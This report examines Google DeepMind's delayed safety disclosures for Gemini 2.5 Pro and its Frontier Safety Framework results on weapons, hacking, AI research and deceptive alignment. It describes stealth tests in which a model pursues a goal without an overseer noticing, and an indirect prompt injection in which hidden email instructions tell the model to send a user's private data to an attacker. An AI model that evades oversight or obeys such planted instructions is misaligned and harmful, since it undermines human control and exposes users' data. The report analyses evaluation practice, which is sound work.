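# Google DeepMind's June 2025 Gemini 2.5 technical report and the delayed disclosure of its safety results

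## What Google had promised, and the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report (May 2024 to 16 April 2025)

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a large language model that answers written prompts and can also take in images, audio and video. It was built by Google DeepMind, the division of Google that develops the Gemini models. Google opened it to the public on 25 March 2025 but published no safety findings that day. It released them in instalments over the next twelve weeks, ending with a long technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), dated 17 June. Google had already published most of the findings on dangerous capabilities by 9 May, in a revised *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), although people often refer to the June report as the belated safety disclosure.

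| Date (2025) | Days since release | What Google put out |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | The model, labelled "experimental", with a launch post and no safety document |
| 16 April | 22 | A first model card, without dangerous-capability results |
| 28 April | 34 | A longer model card, with the first dangerous-capability results |
| 9 May | 45 | A revision of the longer card |
| 17 June | 84 | The technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family |

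A model card is a short document that a developer issues with an AI model to describe its uses, limits and safety test results. Some companies call it a system card. A technical report, in Google's usage, is a longer paper covering design, performance and safety. The first *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that model cards carry the "essential information" and that a technical report follows once for each model family, after the family reaches general availability, the stage at which Google calls a model finished. The public can use "experimental" and "preview" versions before then, so people may have been using a model for months when Google publishes the fullest account of its safety.

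The tests at issue come from the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google DeepMind's policy for checking whether its models have capabilities that could cause severe harm. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced it on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. They described the risks as beyond the reach of existing models and aimed to have the framework fully working by early 2025. Google issued the second version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), on 4 February 2025, and it was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Google DeepMind (2025) revised the framework again that September and added a further tier of capability levels in April 2026.

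Under the framework, Google first identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then defines the minimum ability a model would need for each. A model that reaches this minimum, called a critical capability level (CCL), may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google puts mitigations in place. One CCL for cyber attacks describes a model that helps with high-impact attacks so much that they cost a tenth or less of what they would with the AI tools of 2024. Another describes a model that substantially increases a poorly resourced group's ability to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. There are also CCLs for speeding up AI research and for deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

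Google then runs "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold set below the CCL. A model that crosses an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the CCL, but it might do so before the next round of tests. Google must then look more closely and draw up a response plan, which can include holding back deployment.

If a model has reached a CCL for misuse, the framework requires a governance body inside the company to approve a safety case, which is an argument that the risks are now acceptably low. The approval must come before general availability, but not necessarily before the first public release. The passage on disclosure covers informing governments, and Google did not promise in the framework to publish test results.

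### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The most specific of Google's promises dates from July 2023, when it and several other AI companies agreed to eight commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth, the companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations conducted, including those of dangerous capabilities as far as it is responsible to disclose them. It should also cover important limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of the adversarial testing used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

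"Within scope" meant generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Gemini 2.5 Pro very likely met that definition, since Google presented it as the leader overall, although the company's own comparison showed rivals ahead on a few benchmarks (Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3% on a test of software engineering, against 63.8% for Gemini). The companies intended the commitments to stay in effect until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

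In October 2023 Google signed up to a G7 code of conduct with a similar line on public reporting. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, Google and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, said the commitments would "help establish important best practices on frontier AI safety". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* confirms the summit's dates, though some press reports place it in February 2024.

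The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Three of them matter most here:

- In paragraph I the companies undertake to "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems" at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system". They should consider results from outside evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate".
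- In paragraph VII they undertake to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", that is, of paragraphs I to VI. They may hold back what would "increase risk", or what would give away commercial secrets to an extent "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then they are to pass the withheld detail to trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".
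- In paragraph VIII they undertake to "explain how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of their models.

The preamble includes a separate pledge, in a list of current best practices that the companies affirmed, to "publicly report" their models' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use." The list follows the headings of the White House commitments almost item for item but omits the explanation of what a report should contain. Anyone who wants to hold Google to specific contents therefore has to rely on the 2023 White House text.

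All of these pledges were voluntary, and none sets a deadline for publishing a report on a new model. The only deadline in the Seoul text, which Google met, is for each company's general safety framework, due by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under Paragraph I, the risk assessment has to come before deployment, but a company could do it privately without anyone outside knowing. Paragraph VII is supposed to address this problem, but it has no time limit.

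The missing date gives Google some leeway, though probably less than it seems. The White House pledge's stated purpose was for users to understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and a report that arrives weeks after they start using a system serves that purpose badly.

### The "experimental" release

Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, announced the model in *Gemini 2.5*, a post on Google's blog. He called it an experimental version and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The post covers reasoning, coding and how much material the model can take in at once, and does not contain the word "safety".

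At launch, developers could use the model in Google AI Studio, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Four days later, on 29 March, Google extended access to free users of the app, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap" (Android Authority, 2025). Google's monthly round-up, *The latest AI news we announced in March*, listed the opening to all Gemini users among the company's achievements.

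The label matters because Google ties its fullest safety reporting to general availability. A footnote in the framework defines that stage as public deployment "intended for production use and without the imposition of significant user or use restrictions". Gemini 2.5 Pro arguably did not qualify in March, because limits on use still applied and Kavukcuoglu wrote that pricing for "scaled production use" would follow in the coming weeks. Google could therefore consistently say that its technical report was not yet due.

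The experimental label is a weaker reason for publishing nothing at all. The footnote's wording makes general availability one kind of public deployment among others. The White House pledge applies to "public releases" and has no exemption for experimental ones. The Seoul text applies to "deploying" a model and doesn't define the word, but a model that anyone can open in a free app is deployed in the ordinary sense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made much the same point within days in *Gemini 2.5 is the new SoTA* ("state of the art"). He acknowledged the label and called this "a rather widespread release". He also quoted Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, who had said that this would be the company's first experimental model with higher usage limits and billing.

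Mowshowitz's post quotes early remarks by Peter Wildeford and Thomas Woodside, who work on AI policy. Both objected that the documents were missing, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. Wildeford noted that Google had not published such information for Gemini 2.0 either. He did not think the gap was dangerous yet, but he called it "a bad norm as AI capabilities increase" and wanted Google to publish model cards regularly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

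Woodside thought it was already a concern, citing Anthropic's tests of how much its latest model improved people's performance on tasks related to biological weapons. By his account, the improvement was 2.1-fold, and Anthropic treated anything below 2.8-fold as an acceptable risk. He offered a hypothetical: if Google used a similar limit, a stronger model might already be over it, and nobody outside the company could tell without published results. This possibility explains why critics cared more about the dangerous-capability tests than about the rest of the paperwork.

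Mowshowitz agreed with Woodside about the urgency but attributed Google's silence to "operational incompetence" rather than concealment. He wrote that Google shares little about its products in general.

Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI policy, went further the same week. It called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and a breach of both the White House and the Seoul pledges. Its main argument was that under self-regulation, where no law requires testing, publication is the only way outsiders can check that a company tested at all. It acknowledged that OpenAI had also released its Deep Research product without a system card. Google DeepMind had not answered the newsletter's questions before publication.

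Google's first answer on record came on 2 April, in a statement to *Fortune*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the model had gone through "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) repeated the statement and noted that no model card had appeared. If the statement is accurate, Google did at least some of what paragraph I of the Seoul text requires. But the spokesperson did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework by name, so it was still unclear whether Google had run the tests that Woodside was asking about.

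The reporters also asked whether Google had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, or to its American counterpart. Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models. The spokesperson did not answer the question, and Nolan and Kahn suggested that this silence might breach paragraph VIII. That seems a stretch, since the paragraph does not require a company to answer a journalist by a particular date. But Google had not explained the role of outside testers anywhere else either.

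### The model card of 16 April

Google published the first card 22 days after the release. By then it was calling the model a "preview", though the benchmark scores in the card came from the March version, 03-25. Those scores fill a page, with about a dozen benchmarks and five competing models. The safety results take up much less space. Google reported five figures from automated tests, each a change relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002:

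| What Google measured | Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 |
|---|---|
| Violations of content policy, text prompts | −3.6% |
| Violations of content policy, several languages | −2.1% |
| Violations of content policy, image prompts | −4.2% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +12.6% |

The model improved on every measure, since a fall is an improvement in the first three rows and a rise is an improvement in the last two. But Google gave only the changes, not the underlying rates, so the results don't show how safe the model was. A drop of 3.6 percentage points could mean that violations went from 4% of answers to 0.4%, or from 40% to 36.4%. Google wrote that separate "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team carry out to inform release decisions, had found "low violation rates", but it gave no figures. The comparison also skips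 Gemini 2.0, which came between the two models.

None of the five figures concerns weapons, hacking or loss of control. On those subjects, the card has only one bullet point, which lists Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the types of testing Google had done. Google did not name the domains it had tested, give any results, or say whether the model had crossed an alert threshold or reached a CCL. It wrote that reports on dangerous-capability evaluations would appear "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". The main safety limitations it acknowledged were that the model refused some harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when refusing. It mentioned no outside testers.

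Kevin Bankston, a senior adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had already told *Fortune* on 9 April that companies unable to keep such basic promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly". The day after the card came out, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he called the documentation "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency".

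Bankston offered two explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all of its users.

The card counts somewhat against the explanation that testing was unfinished, because Google listed the framework evaluations among activities it had carried out "prior to release". But the card was for the "preview", and Google did not specify whether it meant the release of that version or the one in March. A policy of withholding is closer to what Google described, except that Google was holding the technical report until general availability, not wide access. Free users of the Gemini app had had the model since 29 March.

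A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version of the model family. This defence depends on the pledges having set no deadline for the reports. The spokesperson did not explain why the card could not have included results from tests that Google listed as done.

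Other companies' safety reporting that month was mixed. Meta's card for its Llama 4 model had about as little detail as Google's, and OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Google could hardly say the same of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it was advertising as the best model available. OpenAI did publish a safety report for its stronger o3 and o4-mini models, which it released on the same day Google issued its card.

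Bankston also objected to the spokesperson's phrase "once per model family" for how often Google would publish its fuller safety reports. He took it to mean that Google might stop publishing separate evaluations for fine-tuned versions, such as a model trained further for coding or cybersecurity. Fine-tuning can make a model behave quite differently, so a single report on the family could miss risks that only a later version has.

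## The first dangerous-capability results, in the revised model card (28 April and 9 May 2025)

On 28 April, seven weeks before the technical report, Google replaced the first card with a much longer one containing the results that critics had been asking for. TIME described it as a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. In it, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

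Google revised the card again on 9 May and marked its main changes with notes beginning "Update", so the later text gives a fairly good idea of what the April version contained. Google added results for a new version of the model, 05-06, recalculated a score for machine learning research, and replaced the results on deceptive alignment. The other dangerous-capability findings probably date from 28 April.

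Google may also have edited the card between 28 April and 9 May. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) announced the 05-06 version on 6 May, a couple of weeks earlier than planned. According to 9to5Google, Google said that day that it had updated the card for the new version and that developers who requested 03-25 would now get 05-06 automatically.

As of 9 May, Google reported the following:

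| Domain | 03-25 | 05-06 | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | More detailed answers than earlier models, but no consistent help with the hardest steps | No result | Not reached |
| Cybersecurity, new benchmark | 6/8 easy, 11/28 medium, 4/12 hard | 5/8 easy, 13/28 medium, 4/12 hard | Reached for one of two CCLs |
| Cybersecurity, older tests | 75/76 easy, 10/13 medium, 1/13 hard | No result | Not reached |
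| Machine learning research | Average score of 0.73 | No result | Not reached |
| Deceptive alignment | 2/5 stealth, 2/11 situational awareness | No result | Not reached |

Google's conclusion was that the model had not reached a CCL in any domain.

### How an alert threshold works

Google wrote that it sets its alert thresholds "significantly below the actual CCLs". If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL.

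If the tested model's ability is below the alert threshold, and ability grows before the next tests by no more than the gap between the threshold and the CCL, then it will still be below the CCL when those tests are run. This reasoning fails if ability grows by more than the gap, or if the tests underestimate the model's ability.

Google based the claim about growth on *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by its own researchers. The paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, research effort and data. The assumption allows for surprises if they are rare, moderate in size and confined to narrow skills.

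The paper's evidence for this is reasonably good, but it leaves room for sizeable errors. One study it cites predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. On individual tasks, the researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring above 90% in one step. They also acknowledged that someone outside the company could suddenly make a model already in use more capable by discovering a better way to prompt or equip it.

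The assumption also concerns inputs, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about calendar time. If research speeds up, models could gain the same capabilities in far fewer weeks. Tests at fixed dates would then be less reassuring than tests after each large increase in computing power. Google set no testing interval in its February 2025 framework. It said only that it intended to test its strongest models "regularly", as well as any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. Google can test more often or lower the thresholds if progress makes the safety buffer too small.

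Outsiders can't check the size of the buffer because Google did not publish the test scores that correspond to its thresholds. This is the main complaint about Google's cybersecurity results in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 critique that also covers OpenAI and Anthropic. The critique accepts that the scores look low enough to support Google's conclusion, but objects that Google never explained which results would have changed that conclusion.

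### What the tests of Gemini 2.0 could establish

Google wrote in the card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 "gave us confidence" that Gemini 2.5 would probably stay below the CCLs. This reasoning follows from its use of alert thresholds. Under this approach, Google can release a new model before anyone has run the dangerous-capability tests on it, provided that the previous model's results were reassuring enough.

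It is unclear from the card whether that happened in March, because Google gave no dates for its tests of 2.5 Pro. In the 16 April card, Google had listed the framework evaluations among activities "held prior to release". By 9 May, it had removed the words "prior to release" and taken the framework evaluations out of that list. It described the framework testing in a separate sentence, in the present tense ("we perform testing"). Google's statement to reporters in early April does not settle the question either.

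Google found 2.5 Pro to be below every CCL, as predicted from the tests of Gemini 2.0. But 2.5 Pro did cross the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the CCL for help with high-impact cyber attacks. Google could learn this only by testing 2.5 Pro directly, because the tests of 2.0 supported a conclusion about the CCL but not about its alert threshold.

If Google ran those tests after 25 March, the public was using the model before the company knew about the warning. If it ran them earlier, it released the model knowing about it, and was still "putting in place" its response plan when it wrote the card. Neither sequence would breach the framework, which sets no deadline for a response plan and requires approval of a safety case only for models that have reached a CCL. The Seoul pledge to assess risks before deployment is harder to apply, because an inference from an older model is arguably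 a risk assessment, though a weaker one than most readers of the pledge would expect.

Google reasoned the same way about 05-06. Because 03-25 had stayed below the other alert thresholds, Google concluded that 05-06 was unlikely to reach the corresponding CCLs and did not repeat those tests. It reran only some of the cybersecurity evaluations, because 03-25 had reached the alert threshold there. The card doesn't show whether Google reran them before 6 May.

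### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

To check whether the model could help a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties, Google used two kinds of internal test.

The first was six sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, drawn from three outside sources. Google shuffled the answer options over 100 runs and averaged the results to reduce the effect of lucky guesses and option order. It treated the knowledge in these questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a low score would help rule out danger, but a high score would not establish it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every set, so the questions had become less useful for ruling out danger.

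The assessment therefore relied mostly on the second kind, open-ended questions. Experts in each field graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and how far someone could act on them. Some questions were at a beginner's level, and others would challenge a specialist with a doctorate and years of experience. The experts found the answers more detailed and accurate than those of earlier models, and in some areas "potentially actionable". Google nonetheless concluded that the model did not "consistently or completely" get a user through the key bottlenecks. It added that Gemini 2.0 could already produce much of the same material.

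The open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear risks but not chemical ones. Google wrote that its external testers covered chemistry, but it reported only internal results in the card, so the published evidence on chemical weapons consisted of multiple-choice scores.

AI Lab Watch objected that Google gave no human scores for comparison, so readers could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger. The criticism is fair, because "consistently or completely" is a judgement, and Google published neither the grades nor the standard behind it. Other developers shared this failing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares how developers report such tests, ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro's documentation among the most detailed of that spring, alongside OpenAI's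 for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude 4.

### Cybersecurity

Google has two CCLs for cyber attacks. A model reaches Cyber Autonomy Level 1 if it drastically lowers the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example by automating them. It reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it allows a tenfold cut in the cost of high-impact attacks, such as those on well-defended organisations or critical infrastructure.

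To test whether the model could fully automate cyberattacks, Google used an older set of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of text. The model solved nearly all the easy exercises and most of the medium ones, but only 1 of the 13 hard ones. Google took this as evidence that it could not. Google did not use these exercises to judge uplift, because a model that fails them could still speed up a human attacker at stages they don't cover.

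Google measured uplift with a newer benchmark from *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and picked out seven typical kinds of attack. They then looked for the stages that take attackers the most time, money or expertise, because AI help would make the most difference there. They matched those stages to 50 challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs. The challenges are not public, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In the researchers' own trial, the model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge.

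Two of the 50 challenges are trivial checks that a model can follow instructions. Of the other 48, 03-25 solved 21 and 05-06 solved 22. Google described the easy challenges as college-student level, the medium ones as graduate-student level and the hard ones as experienced-professional level. The two versions' scores differ by one or two challenges in each of the easy and medium groups and are the same in the hard group, which is too little difference to show that either version was better at hacking.

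The improvement over the previous generation is much clearer. Rodriguez and colleagues had tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 4 of the 8 easy challenges, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones, or 9 in all. Flash models are smaller than Pro models, so the comparison overstates the progress between generations, and the test set-ups may have differed. Even so, an increase from 9 to 21 is large for a method that depends on capabilities growing gradually.

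Google concluded that the model was below the uplift CCL because it failed most of the hard challenges, which Google considered representative of real attacks. But Google thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach the CCL. Its response plan included more frequent testing and faster work on mitigations. Google did not describe those mitigations or say which of its governance bodies had approved the plan, although the framework requires such approval.

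The results also depend on the tools the testers gave the model. Google barred internet access for security reasons and dropped five older exercises that needed it, but a real attacker would not face that restriction. AI Lab Watch argues more generally that companies underestimate their models' capabilities by withholding useful tools, and that they publish too little for outsiders to judge by how much.

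### Machine learning research

A model reaches one of the two CCLs in this domain if it can fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost. It reaches the other if it can substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the pace between 2020 and 2024.

Google tested for both with RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each takes a skilled person several hours. In one, the model must speed up a training script without changing the model that the script produces. Google left out two problems that need internet access and ran the other five. It scored attempts relative to a good human-written solution, with 1 meaning the model did equally well.

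The average score in the card's table of results is 0.73, but a few pages later Google wrote that the model achieves "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" on average. According to a note, Google had recalculated the table and a chart using METR's method. AI Lab Watch reports that Google first gave a score of about 0.15, based on a single attempt at each problem, then raised it to about 0.72 by giving the model credit for several attempts. The 10–30% figure is probably left over from the first calculation.

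The correction also weakened the evidence for Google's conclusion on the second CCL. Google had no dedicated test for this CCL, so it argued that a model with "poor median performance" on RE-Bench was unlikely to speed up much of the research process. That argument holds for a typical attempt, but a researcher can run a model many times and keep the best result, and by that measure the model came much closer to the human-written solution. Google's cautious answer, "likely no", still seems reasonable because five short problems are a small part of AI research, but Google left its reasoning unchanged after the correction.

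Google also described one attempt it found impressive, in which the model had to build a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations. It did so by borrowing from a little-used design in the research literature, and Google wrote that "in effect, creativity is substituted by knowledge".

### Deceptive alignment

A model reaches the first of the two CCLs for deceptive alignment when it is good enough at understanding its situation and acting unnoticed that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. It reaches the second when this remains true even if someone monitors its output, including its written reasoning.

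Google tested the two abilities separately. In the stealth challenges, the model has to pursue a goal without making an overseer suspicious. In the situational-awareness challenges, it has to work out facts about the system it is running in and use them. The model solved 2 of the 5 stealth challenges and 2 of the 11 situational-awareness challenges. It did about as well as people on its two best stealth challenges, but failed all 50 trials on eight of the situational-awareness challenges. Because the first CCL requires both abilities, Google concluded that the model had not reached it, and so could not have reached the stricter second one.

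These figures come from newer versions of the tests than those used for the April results. Google wrote that it had changed the tests too much since Gemini 2.0 to compare the results, so the figures can't show a trend either.

### Other changes since the first card

In the 16 April model card, Google had promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities. In the 9 May version, it included such results in the card itself and replaced that promise with a statement that it might update model cards from time to time. It still promised a technical report after general availability.

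The ordinary safety scores changed too, even for the version that Google had already reported on. All the figures are changes relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro 002:

| What Google measured | 03-25, in the April card | 03-25, in the May card | 05-06, in the May card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of content policy, text prompts | −3.6% | −7.0% | −8.6% |
| Violations of content policy, several languages | −2.1% | −2.1% | −1.9% |
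| Violations of content policy, image prompts | −4.2% | −0.8% | −2.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% | +7.9% |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +12.6% | +4.3% | +10.9% |

Google attributed the differences from earlier cards to "new and improved evaluations" and said it was still refining its automatic grader and its sets of test questions. The new tests nearly doubled 03-25's measured improvement on text prompts and removed most of its measured improvement on image prompts. Changes that large make it hard to conclude much from any single figure in either card.

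## What the technical report of 17 June 2025 added, changed and left out

Google's technical report is about 70 pages long and covers the smaller Flash models as well as 2.5 Pro. Much of it describes training, benchmark scores and uses of the model, including an outside developer's project in which 2.5 Pro completed the video game *Pokémon Blue*. Safety takes up about 20 of the 38 pages before the list of references.

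Google reached the same conclusions about dangerous capabilities as in the revised card. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a CCL in any domain, but it had passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the CCL for help with high-impact attacks. Google was still "putting in place" the response plan it had mentioned on 9 May.

These conclusions were not prominent. In the introduction, Google mentioned that the 2.5 models lecture users less, but not how 2.5 Pro had done on the Frontier Safety Framework tests. Those results start on page 26. When Google posted the report on the preprint site arXiv in July, it added two sentences to the introduction, stating that some capabilities had increased significantly and that the model had reached no CCL. It did not change the dangerous-capability figures or the account of external testing.

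Google changed some of its reasoning between May and June. It dropped the statement that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence about 2.5, and wrote instead that it had run its full set of tests because 2.5 Pro was markedly better than 2.0 Pro. It also weakened its claim about alert thresholds. In May, it wrote that if a model stays below a threshold, "we can assume" that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the CCL. In June, it wrote only that they were "unlikely" to reach it, which fits better with its own researchers' view that surprises can happen. Google still gave no dates for the tests, so the report does not show whether it ran them before the March release.

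### The May and June figures

| Test | 03-25, in the May card | 05-06, in the May card | June report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, newer benchmark: easy | 6/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 |
| Cybersecurity, newer benchmark: medium | 11/28 | 13/28 | 14/28 |
| Cybersecurity, newer benchmark: hard | 4/12 | 4/12 | 6/12 |
| Cybersecurity, older tests | 75/76 easy, 10/13 medium, 1/13 hard | No result | 74/76 easy, 11/13 medium, 1/13 hard |
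| Machine learning research | Average of 0.73, where 1 equals a good human-written solution | No result | Best runs at 50–125% of the best expert solutions |
| Deceptive alignment | 2/5 stealth, 2/11 situational awareness | No result | Same totals, from tests of 03-25 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | No consistent help with the hardest steps | No result | Same conclusion |

Google labelled its June table as covering versions "up to" 06-05, but wrote in the text that its conclusion held for versions up to 06-17, for which it gave no separate results. The mismatch may be harmless, since the two dates are only twelve days apart.

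A bigger problem is that readers can't tell from "up to" which version produced each result. The deceptive-alignment tests, for example, used the March version, 03-25. Google also revised some of those success rates slightly without explaining why, such as from 46% to 42% of 50 trials on one challenge.

### Repeated attempts at the cyber challenges

The rise from 4 to 6 hard challenges solved is probably the most important change in the table. In May, Google had based its conclusion about uplift largely on the model's failure at most of these challenges. In June, it called the model's aptitude for them "surprisingly high".

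Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of N attempts. The June report disclosed N, which the May card had not. N was 30 to 50 for 2.5 Pro, depending on the challenge, and 10 to 30 for the other Gemini models in the comparison.

The number of attempts can make a large difference. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N:

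| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 30 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A challenge that the model has a 2% chance of solving on each attempt would therefore count as solved 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 64% of the time with 50, with no change in the model. If five of the hard challenges were like this, the expected number solved among them would rise from about 0.9 to 3.2, a larger rise than the whole increase between May and June. Extra attempts make little difference on challenges that the model solves fairly reliably.

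The comparison with older Gemini models is therefore somewhat biased in favour of 2.5 Pro. The comparison with May is harder to judge, because nobody outside Google knows how many attempts it allowed then. If Google allowed 30 to 50 attempts both times, extra attempts can't explain the rise, although a difference of two challenges could still be chance.

Some of the gain is probably real, because the model also improved at ordinary programming between the two documents, from 76.5% to 82.2% on a code-editing test. Google could have made this much clearer by publishing how often the model succeeded at each challenge, as it did for some of the deceptive-alignment tests.

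There is a good case for counting a single success as a pass. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, endorses Anthropic's earlier reasoning that if a model passes a task 10% of the time, developers can probably raise that rate a lot with little effort. Attackers can also try again, at least if their failures don't alert the target. This supports giving every model many attempts, but comparing models is only fair if they all get the same number.

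The higher score also made Google's conclusion on uplift harder to assess. Google changed its statement that the model struggled with "most" of the hard challenges to "many", but kept the same conclusion. It published neither the score that would indicate the uplift CCL nor an argument for why 6 out of 12 falls short, though a model that solves half the challenges may still be far from cutting the cost of a major attack tenfold. AI Lab Watch had made the same complaint about the May results eight days before the report, and the higher score strengthens it.

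Google judged two of the three older sets of cyber tests too easy for its models and the third too difficult, so they gave "little signal" about progress. Its conclusion that the model could not automate whole attacks now depended mainly on the third set, where the model again solved 1 of 13 challenges.

### Machine learning research

The June report has new results on RE-Bench, the set of research engineering problems, and explains much more fully how Google calculated them. As before, Google used five of the seven problems.

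Following METR's method, Google estimated how good the model's best attempt at a problem would be if it had 32 hours, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. It carried out 64 short runs and 24 long ones, then repeatedly drew random samples of 43 or 16 runs and took the best score in each sample. On one problem, the model can't see its own score and so couldn't pick out its best attempt, so Google used the average instead.

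The model's best runs scored 50% to 125% as high as the best human-written solutions and beat the best expert on two problems. Selecting only the top score would also pick up any run in which the model cheated its way there, but Google checked how the best runs had earned their scores and found no obvious cheating.

In May, Google had written that the model was "still far from matching human performance" on RE-Bench. In June it could no longer say this, and instead disclosed that its alert threshold for full automation of AI research was higher than human performance and that the model's average across the problems was still below that threshold. Google justified the threshold by saying that the problems are short and need little background knowledge, so it expected AI systems to match people on them much sooner than on real research.

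This is a sensible argument, since a research project that takes months is very different from a problem designed to take eight hours. But Google revealed how the threshold compared with human performance only after the model had outperformed experts on part of the benchmark. It didn't disclose the threshold score or when it chose that score, so outsiders can't rule out that Google raised the threshold.

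The evidence on the other CCL, for substantially speeding up AI progress, is weaker. Google again answered "likely no" without a dedicated test. It had previously cited the model's median performance on RE-Bench, but now argued that a model below the alert threshold for full automation probably couldn't speed up much of the research process either.

That doesn't follow very well. A model could double the pace of research while people still do the parts it can't, and it could be very useful while falling below a threshold set higher than human performance. Google had accepted this point for hacking, where it did not use its older cyber tests to judge uplift. Even so, "likely no" seems the best guess for a mid-2025 model.

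### Ordinary safety and security

Google's other safety results were less favourable than in May. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro, content-policy violations on English text prompts were down by only 0.9 percentage points, whereas in May Google had reported a fall of 8.6 points for 05-06. Violations on image prompts were up by 1.8 points, after a reported fall of 2.8 in May. Tone and instruction following, however, showed larger improvements than in May.

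Google warned that it had updated the text tests and that their results were not comparable with those in earlier model cards. It gave no such warning about the image test, so the model may really have become worse there. Google had trained the 2.5 models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and it expected this to affect the automated scores. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found them overwhelmingly to be false alarms or not serious.

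The report also includes some absolute rates, which the model cards' tables of safety results lacked. When Google used other Gemini models to try to provoke 2.5 Pro into breaking its rules on dangerous content, they succeeded 24.3% of the time, compared with 43.5% for 1.5 Pro.

Google also tested "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. Here, the instructions were in an email and directed the model to send the user's private information to the attacker. Three automated methods of writing these instructions succeeded in 61.4%, 63.8% and 30.8% of test scenarios. Each rate is at least 35 percentage points lower than for 1.5 Pro, but still high for an assistant that can read and send someone's email.

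These results and a short account of bias in how the models describe people in images bring the report closer to the broad coverage that Google promised the White House in 2023.

### External testing

The largest addition is about two and a half pages on tests by outside groups, which Google had only mentioned in the May card.

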